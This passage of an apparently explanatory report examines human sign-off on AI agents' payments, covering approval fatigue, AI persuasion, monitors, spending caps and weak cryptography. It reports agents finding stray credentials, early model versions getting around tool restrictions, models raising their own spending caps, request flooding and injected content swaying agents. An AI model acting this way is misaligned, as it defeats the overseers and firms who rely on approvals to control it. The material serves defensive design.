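Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the new screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase). When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either design, perhaps because one sentence cannot convey a long chain.

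The human reviewers did much worse than the simulated approver that compared every detail. Even when the violation was visible in the action itself, reviewers with the new screen approved 7 of 40 harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed from those of Kodathala and colleagues, but it suggests that 3% is far too optimistic for a finance manager.

Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which presumably kept the volunteers alert. A firm might see one harmful request in a thousand. At the volunteers' refusal rates, a manager with the best screen would then refuse about 140 legitimate requests for each harmful one that arrived, and would still approve about a quarter of the harmful ones. In practice, a manager who almost never saw a harmful request would probably refuse fewer of both kinds.

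The monitor can also block actions automatically. Hossain and colleagues tested it on agents built on two small language models, with 120 attacks each. The agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of these runs without the monitor, and in 6 and 7 with it. The monitor slightly reduced the number of legitimate tasks they finished out of 120, from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. In a separate test of detection, it identified 89.2% of violations. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when Hossain and colleagues removed its memory of those steps.

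All of this depends on a complete record. When some events were missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80, and because it blocked whatever it was unsure of, the agent finished only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. A missed event could also make the screen show a confident but false statement of what the action would do. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers might trust such a statement too much, and their study included no false ones. As with the description files for hardware wallets, the signer gets something easier to read but has to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

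Even a correct account of the consequences omits why the agent chose the action. Suppose the firm asks its agent to find the best supplier of desks, and one supplier's website contains planted praise that sways the agent. The manager then sees an accurate request to pay a real supplier the right price for desks that the firm did want. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a test for this. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision on a request q after reading data d, then adding irrelevant material δ should make no difference:

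J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

None of the 11 agent defences they examined fully provides this property together with the three others they consider necessary. CaMeL, for example, controls which tools the agent uses and where data flows, but it does not stop a biased product review from changing the agent's opinion. To detect that, the manager would have to compare the desks independently, which is the work the firm had given to the agent.

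## Whether a signer can be persuaded or worn down

The finance manager can sign a harmful payment even when the screen shows exactly what will happen. Late in a long day, approval fatigue may lead them to sign without reading. They may also read the request, feel uneasy, and still defer to the agent because it is nearly always right. Or the agent may persuade them with a false argument. A shorter queue helps with fatigue but does little to stop the manager from believing a false argument.

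### How often people say yes

Most of the field data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9% of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, and infers that they review plans more carefully than commands. That may be right, but people also reject a sound plan because they prefer another, and they seldom have such preferences about routine commands.

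Users' attempts to stop the approval requests are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

People also let an agent act without any approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did it in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that they still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. This can work for code, because a developer can usually restore an earlier version. It is a poor substitute for approving payments, because the money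 may be gone before the manager interrupts.

### What people miss

The often-repeated figure that people miss about a third of an agent's risky commands comes from a browser game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes over 40,000 runs of the game, in which players made 409,000 decisions to approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed one threat in three. Players missed 12% of the plainly destructive commands, but 35% of those that tried to access something outside the task, such as stored credentials. They also blocked many harmless commands, and only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

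The game's author says it is not an academic study. About 34% of the commands were threats and the players knew to look for them, which made the game easier than real work, but the time pressure probably made it harder.

Anthropic's own experiment was closer to ordinary work. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

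Some of that decline may not be fatigue, because testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check. A manager who guards the firm's money would probably miss fewer than 86% of threats, but one who sees a single threat among a thousand requests would probably miss more than a third.

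An agent could also deliberately tire a signer by sending a flood of requests. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this attack on their approval system, and it succeeded every time when nothing limited the flood. It still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials when the system limited the rate of requests, allowed only one pending request at a time and imposed a lockout after repeated refusals. The approver was simulated with assumed error rates, so these figures do not measure how often a flood would defeat a person. The simulation does show that limits reduce the number of chances an attacker gets, but each remaining chance still depends on an imperfect reviewer. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for flooding in seven software products, none of which limited it within a run.

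### Trusting a system that is usually right

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent's help, such as choosing the best applicant or writing a medical report. Each person did three of the nine tasks, and in every task an attack had turned the agent against its user. Afterwards, they answered whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

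| Warning | People who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted them at a suspicious answer | 25.0% |

Across all the groups, only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack. Participants rated the medical task the most dangerous of the nine, yet only 7.3% noticed the attack in it. Technical experts did no better than other people. Li and colleagues argue that the experts did worse, but with the notice alone the rates were 6.8% of 69 experts and 9.6% of 114 others, a difference of a few people. The comparison of warnings is also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of group sizes. If the smaller ones are right, only three more people noticed something with the alert than with the reminder.

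These participants were trying to finish a task and had no reason to think they were supposed to catch problems. A signer should do better, because looking for problems is the signer's job. But three-quarters of the people who got the interrupting alert reported nothing unusual, even though it told them that a particular answer was suspicious.

In *Coding With "Enemy"*, Ye and colleagues (2026) had over 100 developers work with coding agents that had a hidden harmful task. According to *Coding with the Enemy* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, 94% of the developers didn't notice, and 56% accepted the code even when a safety monitor had flagged the harmful step.

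Even diligent reviewers can defer to an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects in some tasks than in others.

Giving signers more information doesn't reliably solve this. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they read long records of an agent's steps. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). That paper also cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb.

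Deferring can even be reasonable for each request considered on its own. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all of a manager's doubts are false alarms, and after dozens of embarrassing ones, the manager will probably ignore the next doubt. Managers need a way to settle a doubt within a minute and without embarrassment, such as comparing the account number with the signed contract.

### Two hundred requests a day

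Small error rates add up. Suppose a manager receives 200 requests every day of the year, one in 1,000 is harmful, and the manager misses 30% of the harmful ones. The firm then approves

200 × 365 × 0.001 × 0.3 ≈ 22

harmful requests a year. At the miss rate of Anthropic's testers, it would approve about 63.

The obvious remedy is to send the manager fewer requests. If the agents do a tenth as much work, the manager approves a tenth as many harmful requests. But firms usually want the same work done with fewer questions, so they add a filter that lets most requests through without review. The table shows the effect of a filter that cuts the manager's load to about 20 requests a day, assuming that a manager with more time might miss only 10% of harmful requests.

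| Arrangement | Harmful requests the filter lets through | Harmful requests the manager approves | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, manager misses 30% | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Perfect filter, manager still misses 30% | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Perfect filter, manager misses 10% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Filter misses 10%, manager misses 10% | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Filter misses 30%, manager misses 10% | 22 | 5 | 27 |

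Removing harmless requests helps only if the manager uses the time saved to examine the rest more closely. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the best screen took a median of 33 seconds per request. At that pace, cutting 200 requests to 20 would reduce review time from almost two hours to eleven minutes. The reviewers also rated their workload at 43 out of 100 with this screen, compared with 27 with a short description, so a firm can probably use good screens only if it sends few requests.

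With these numbers, the filter does more harm than good if it misses over 22% of harmful requests. Kodathala and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation where each request made the approver more likely to accept the next. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about every action and 62% when it asked about none. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% succeeded, mostly through actions it no longer asked about. The ranking of these three policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue.

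Claude Code's auto mode is a filter of this kind. A language model checks each risky action and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user hasn't authorized. In the experiment where people refused 13.6% of the commands, auto mode blocked 89%. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 29%, so it may be above or below the 22% limit. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because auto mode does not check some file edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

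A firm can avoid depending on a model's judgement by using a fixed rule to decide which requests go to the manager, such as all those that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appear irreversible. At that rate, 200 requests a day would shrink to one or two. But Anthropic used Claude to make the estimate, and a reversible action can still do damage before anybody reverses it.

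### Arguing with a signer

The AI-box games suggested that a determined talker can persuade a gatekeeper who expects to resist, but the games were few and secret. Much larger experiments now compare AI systems with human persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table gives the average change in points, relative to the change among people who had chatted about something else.

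| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

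The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted how much people's views shifted, whether or not the claims were true. People were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of the claims were false.

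In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 of their 1,242 participants a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question and a reward for correct ones. Most of them chatted during the quiz with either a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers told the persuader to push for either the right or the wrong answer to each question. When the persuader pushed for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some of them would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the gap of about ten points is more informative than either figure. Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable.

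Two experiments measured what people did. In the fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), which studied romance scams, 46% of people complied with a request from an AI partner and 18% with one from a human partner. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) notes that those conversations lasted a week, so the AI had time to build trust before it asked.

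### From opinions to payments

None of these experiments involved someone with authority over an employer's money, so the results don't directly show how such a person would respond. A 13-point shift in average opinion does not mean 13% more managers would sign. People with a mild view on a policy lose nothing by changing it, and often have no quick way to check what they hear. The quiz takers could lose a small reward, but the rules didn't let them look anything up. A finance manager can open the contract or call the supplier, and may have to explain a bad payment to an auditor. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also far easier than signing for $9,000 of somebody else's money.

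Other differences favour the agent. It needs only one approval, and it can choose which request to argue for and when. The manager has usually worked with it for months and seen it be right. The agent may also know the firm's business better than a stranger on the internet knows British policy, and it can mix true details into a false explanation.

The experiments therefore count against relying on a signer to recognize a bad argument. They provide much less evidence about how often a signer with access to independent records would give in. A manager can compare a payment with a contract, which leaves little to argue about, but has to judge a request for an exception to the rules almost entirely on the argument made for it.

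### The theft from Drift

Thieves persuade and deceive people who hold keys. On 1 April 2026, attackers stole about $280 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. That was the company's first figure, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts the loss at $285 million and attributes the theft to North Korean actors who exploited human trust. Garcia (2026) reported in Fortune that industry experts suspected North Korea the day after the theft.

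Five people held keys to Drift's administrative controls, and any two could authorize a change. According to the security firm BlockSec, the attackers got two of the five to sign harmful transactions in advance, through phishing or misleading requests. Drift had not published a full account when BlockSec wrote, so it isn't clear to what extent the signers were persuaded rather than unaware of what they were signing. As far as these accounts show, no AI agent took part.

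Whichever it was, two people's mistakes were enough, and the arrangement lacked two protections that could have limited the damage. The approvals did not expire promptly, so the attackers could choose when to use them. There was also no delay between authorizing a change and making it. A delay might have let the other three keyholders notice the change and stop it. Blockaid, which sells a co-signing service, reports that Drift had moved to this arrangement only days earlier.

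### Delay, test requests and silence

A delay helps against persuasion because the agent can no longer rely on claiming that a payment is urgent, and somebody has time to look again. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a firm would delay a payment by hours or days, and the experiments didn't measure how much of the effect remains the next day. A second look by a different person is therefore safer than one by the same manager. A delay doesn't reduce fatigue if the second look is just one more approval to click through in a queue.

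Test requests address fatigue more directly. The firm occasionally sends the manager a harmful request that cannot execute even if signed, and records the answer. Suppose the manager gets 20 real requests a day, of which 1% are harmful. Adding one test a day raises the share of requests that should be refused to almost 6%, so refusing becomes a normal part of the job. After 100 tests, the firm also knows the manager's miss rate to within about nine percentage points, which it could otherwise learn only from its losses.

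However, there is little evidence about whether tests improve vigilance. Li and colleagues report that over 90% of the users who perceived the risks in their experiment said they would be more cautious afterwards. But this is only a stated intention, and Li and colleagues also found that knowing a task was risky hardly helped people notice an attack. Tests that resemble past frauds may also train the manager to catch only frauds of that kind.

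Removing the agent's free text has better support. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, it protected the credulous approver. In Anthropic's auto mode, the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's words, "so the agent can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". When Anthropic included those words along with the results of the agent's tools, the checking model did worse at catching actions that went too far. Shortening the explanation is not enough, because the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater when limited to human length.

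If the manager can't see the agent's explanation, they may take longer to learn that a supplier really has changed banks. The firm could let the agent choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as "new account", so the manager knows what to check. It should also watch the remaining fields, because an agent that can write a payment reference or name a file can still show the manager a few persuasive words.

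A stricter version is to choose a signer who never talks to the agent. The person who works with the agent every day is the most likely to trust it, and also wants the task finished. An accountant in another office has neither reason to approve a request. But the accountant knows less about the work, and may refuse good requests or call the finance manager about them. If the manager then repeats what the agent said, the accountant hears the agent's argument from a trusted colleague. To avoid this, the accountant needs to get the facts from the contract or the supplier.

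## Whether every route to the effect passes through the signer

An accountant who telephones every supplier can stop only the payments that reach the accountant. If the agent can also pay with a company card, the firm may lose money even though no one has deceived the accountant or worn them down. The designer therefore has to make the approval gate the only route to the effect.

To ensure that every payment passes through the signer, it is easier to start with the accounts and cards the money leaves from than with the agent. An agent with a computer has too many possible routes to list, but a small firm might have only two bank accounts and three cards. If each of them blocks any payment the signer hasn't approved, it doesn't matter which route the agent finds.

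### Credentials within the agent's reach

Agents do find other routes, as PocketOS's agent did when it came across a token in an unrelated file. Breckenridge and colleagues cite early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which repeatedly got around the restrictions on their tools. In some cases these versions searched for credentials and reached resources that Anthropic had withheld. An agent working in a browser may not need to search for credentials, because browsers stay logged in to many services.

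For the invoice agent, closing the other routes might look like this:

| Route to the firm's money | What would close it |
|---|---|
| The bank's website, where someone is still logged in | The bank requires the signer's approval however the order arrives |
| A company card number in an old email | The firm cancels the card, or the card issuer asks the signer about each purchase |
| A standing order that the agent can edit | The bank treats a changed payee or amount as a new payment |
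| An email telling a supplier to go ahead with an order | The firm tells suppliers that only a signed purchase order commits it |

The email is easy to overlook because it moves no money. But the supplier then delivers real goods and sends a genuine invoice, and a signer who compares the invoice with the delivery will find that they match.

According to Breckenridge and colleagues, some banks that can't tell authorized agents from rogue ones have begun to close these routes themselves, by blocking agents or limiting them to read-only access. Read-only access suits the invoice agent well, which can still check the firm's statements and draft payments but can't send any.

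### Where the approval is checked

Many frameworks for building agents pause the agent until a person approves. Breckenridge and colleagues cite LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Claude Code as examples. In these products, the approval is a message between programs on the computer where the agent runs, so an agent with enough control of that computer could send the approval itself or disable the pause.

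The check is safer in the service that carries out the action. That service should also confirm that the approval comes from a current signer and hasn't been used before. An early version of Jing's system allowed approvals to be reused, and it blocked only 77.8% of the attacks that tested for this. It blocked all of them after approvals were limited to a single use. In the corrected version, the program that executes the action also records that the approval has been used. If a separate program had to record this and failed, the approval would stay valid.

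If the bank won't check signatures, the firm can put its only bank login on a separate machine that checks them. That machine becomes part of the gate. DigiNotar's signing servers were in the same position, but they signed without checking that anyone had approved. Files on the agent's own computer need similar protection. Breckenridge and colleagues note that this requires an isolated local service, because otherwise the agent can change the files directly.

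### Control of the rules

A $10,000 cap doesn't limit an agent that can change it to $1 million. In the wallet experiment by Breckenridge and colleagues, nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once in 20 runs when they had access to the channel that carried the approval codes. The researchers told Circle, the payments company that provides the wallet, in September 2026. Circle then added a warning to its documentation that users should never give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the codes, and should enter the codes themselves.

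Breckenridge and colleagues call this sensible but point out that it makes the user responsible for keeping the agent away from the inbox. They would rather have Circle require approval on a trusted device for every change to a spending policy.

Changing a rule should be at least as hard as the most harmful action that the change would permit. Suppose a $50,000 payment needs A signatures and a change to the policy needs C. If the new policy can let any one of the same signers approve the payment, an attacker has to deceive only

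min(A, C)

signers. With A = 3 and C = 1, the firm believes that three people protect its large payments, but one does.

Jing stores hashes of the gate and its rules where the agent can't write, so that any later change to either is detectable. Jing's tests also include 32 cases in which something is broken, such as a lost or corrupted policy file. If a gate allowed everything whenever it couldn't read its policy, an agent could get any action approved by damaging the file.

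The list of signers needs the same protection as the rules. Under the channel theorem, the bank must be able to tell a genuine device's key from one the agent made, including whenever someone replaces a lost device. Breckenridge and colleagues found that approval apps often fall back to text messages or to enrollment from a backup. These fallbacks are reasonable for logging in, where people need a way back into their accounts, but they give an agent an easier way to approve a payment. In the World app's system, an existing device can approve a new one. A service that checks only the resulting proof can't tell which device made it, so the number of devices that can approve may grow without the service detecting it.

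A firm rarely replaces a signer's device, so the process can be slow. The firm could require a wait of several days and notify every other signer. Breckenridge and colleagues also count a bank branch as a possible substitute for a trusted device, because a manager can talk to the staff there without going through the agent's computer.

Exceptions to the sandbox's limits are harder to protect. When nobody is watching Jing's agent, the sandbox refuses anything outside those limits. When a person is present, the agent can ask for wider access, and the person decides whether to grant it. Jing left this route out of the tests and warns that people can be persuaded.

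### Limits on totals

A cap on each payment doesn't limit how many payments the agent makes. Circle's wallets therefore let users cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. If d, w and m are the caps for any period of 1, 7 and 30 days, then the most that an agent can spend in T whole days is

L(T) = min(d × T, w × ⌈T/7⌉, m × ⌈T/30⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The table compares three sets of limits for an agent that makes forty payments of up to $9,900 every day, supposing that the accounts hold enough money.

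| Time until someone notices | $10,000 per payment only | Also $25,000 a day | Also $60,000 a week and $150,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $396,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 7 days | $2,772,000 | $175,000 | $60,000 |
| 30 days | $11,880,000 | $750,000 | $150,000 |

These limits hold only if the service tracks spending correctly. A $25,000 daily cap that resets at midnight allows $25,000 just before midnight and the same amount just after, so the service should count spending over the previous 24 hours. It should also reserve each amount before sending the payment, or two requests that arrive together could both use the same remaining allowance. The cap should cover all of the firm's agents together, because ten agents with separate caps could spend ten times as much.

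A cap on total spending can't be much lower than what the firm actually spends. If its real bills come to $140,000 a month, a cap of $150,000 still leaves a thief plenty to take, and the theft would use up the allowance for those bills. The firm can reduce both problems by exempting payments it fixed in advance from the cap, since the signer accepts those only if they match exactly. The cap then has to cover only unplanned payments, which may come to a few thousand dollars. Narrow tokens also need a limit on their total.

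Even a correct total doesn't control the order of actions. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this outside their proof, noting that an agent might hold back some approvals or deliver them in a harmful order. For example, the manager might approve a request to cancel a standing order to the cleaner and another to set up a replacement. If the agent delivers only the second, the firm pays the cleaner twice every month, and each payment has a valid approval. The firm can prevent this by putting both changes in one request that succeeds or fails as a whole.

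### Physical attacks on enclaves

The gate also depends on the hardware that runs it. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on processor enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three used equipment attached to a server's memory, which cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others. The attacks affected enclaves on Intel and AMD processors, and TEE.fail worked against the newer type of memory that current servers use.

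WireTap and TEE.fail could extract the keys that processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an ordinary program look like a genuine enclave. A key service that relies on attestation might then follow its own policy and still send the firm's signing key to that program.

Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves aren't designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. This matters little if the only threat is software, because an agent can't attach equipment to a server by itself, but it matters more if the firm doesn't trust the people who run the server. An enclave in a locked data centre may be a good place for a signing key, but the firm then relies on the data centre's physical security as well as on the processor.

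### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Every signature in these designs also depends on mathematics. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that each company had discovered flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods. They are moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

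Britain had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) that Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The agency had learned of it from its US partner. Whitehouse expected it to remain a national security matter that ordinary criminals could not exploit, and he left Britain's 2030 deadline for the most important systems unchanged.

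Nobody has officially named the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier US advice had already preferred the same alternatives. According to Petersson's *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier later said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken.

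If the inference is right, it affects most kinds of signing device. Petersson notes that security keys, phones, TPMs and HSMs widely use these curves. A device picks a secret number d and publishes Q = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. Computing Q from d is easy, but recovering d from Q should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Anyone who could recover d would have the signing key without touching the device, and could forge approvals that bypass the trusted screen, the tamper-resistant case and the attentive manager.

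No one knows how practical this would be. Petersson cites one speculative estimate that the work has fallen to between 2⁶⁴ and 2⁸⁵ steps. A million machines each doing a billion steps a second would need about five hours at the low end and 1,200 years at the high end, so even if the estimate is right, we can't tell from it whether a firm's payments are in danger.

### Signatures that must hold for years

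The bank checks a payment approval within minutes and marks it as used, so a forger in 2030 gains nothing from imitating it. The firm is safe if the bank stops accepting the old key before forgery becomes practical.

Other signatures have to last, such as those on approvals the firm keeps as evidence of who authorized what. If the signature scheme is later broken, these approvals become worthless as evidence, because anyone could have forged them since. To prevent this, the firm can have an outside party date and sign the whole archive under a newer scheme while the old one is still secure, which shows that the approvals existed before anyone could forge them.

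The keys that manufacturers use to vouch for their devices may last as long as the devices and can be difficult to replace. Petersson explains that nobody can update the firmware of an existing YubiKey. When researchers found a flaw in the YubiKey's chip in 2024, owners who wanted a full fix had to replace the device, and they will have to replace it again to get post-quantum signatures. DiMolfetta's *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026) reports a similar warning from the US National Security Agency that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

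A signer whose code nobody can change is safe from tampering, but its algorithm can't be replaced. Letting the manufacturer update the code solves that problem, but whoever controls the updates can then make the device sign anything. An update is therefore another route to the effect, and it needs as many approvals as the most harmful action the device can authorize.

NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends planning for replacement during the move to new standards, since cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to. The new standards may not be the last, and Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, notes that post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature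 scheme that no production system used. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic also published a result about the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main new signature standard. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the method poses no practical threat but left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the standard over the long run. Valsorda instead finds it reassuring that the laboratories looked hard at the standard and found nothing worse.

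The post-quantum signatures that signers need are also behind schedule. A report by the research organisation MITRE found that products already include post-quantum methods for exchanging encryption keys, but that signatures lag, according to Ivezic's *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (2026).

In the meantime, the payment service could require two signatures on each approval, one from an established scheme and one from a post-quantum scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. The same reasoning applies to multisig, because five signers whose devices all use the same curve share a weakness, however different the people are.

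### Proving the gate correct

The gate's own code may contain mistakes too. A formal proof can establish that a program behaves as specified for every possible input, which testing can't do. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. At that rate, Jing's 1,635-line system would take nearly four person-years, far more work than most firms would put into a system for approving invoices.

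AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which may lower that cost. A firm can also settle for a narrower proof, such as one showing only that the gate can't crash with a memory error. seL4's proof, by comparison, covers everything its code is specified to do. A small gate is a good candidate for either kind of proof. Breckenridge and colleagues cite a survey of permission systems for agents that found none with formally verified enforcement.

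Someone still has to state the right theorem. The cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that proofs of this kind are very sensitive to how people formulate the statement, and that checking the statement often takes a human expert. For example, a payment service that accepts the same signature twice still satisfies the theorem that it never pays without a valid signature. The theorem should be that each payment uses up one approval for exactly that payment. Jing's early version accepted the same signature twice, which Jing discovered by running attacks. A design review had missed this flaw and the system's three other defects.

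A proof also rests on assumptions about everything outside the program, typically that the processor works and that nobody can forge a signature. The enclave attacks and the December discoveries cast doubt on those assumptions. A proof can show that the payment service is correct, but it doesn't cover the company card, so the firm still has to make sure that the service is the only way to pay.

### Effects that no signature governs

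An agent can cause harm without requesting anything that a service could refuse. If it advises the manager that a $12,000 claim against a supplier isn't worth pursuing, and the manager drops the claim, the firm loses up to $12,000. At Amazon, too, an agent only gave bad advice, and the engineer acted on it.

An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing. It may leave an invoice unread and cost the firm a discount, or notice a fraud and fail to mention it. Requiring a signature can't force an agent to report something, but a separate program can at least compare open orders with payments and tell the manager when a payment is overdue.

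When a person acts on an agent's advice, the action may still face a check later. If the agent convinces the manager that the firm's reserves should go to a new account, the manager might log in and move them personally. The firm can guard against this by applying the same caps and second signatures to payments that people start. But usually no such check follows a recommendation about whom to hire or which customer complaint to ignore.

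For those decisions, the firm could give a sample of cases to someone who hasn't seen the agent's advice. If 20 of 400 job applications go to an independent reviewer, the firm can compare the two sets of recommendations and look into the differences. It has to pay for 20 full reviews, and the other 380 applicants still depend on whether the manager questions the agent's advice.
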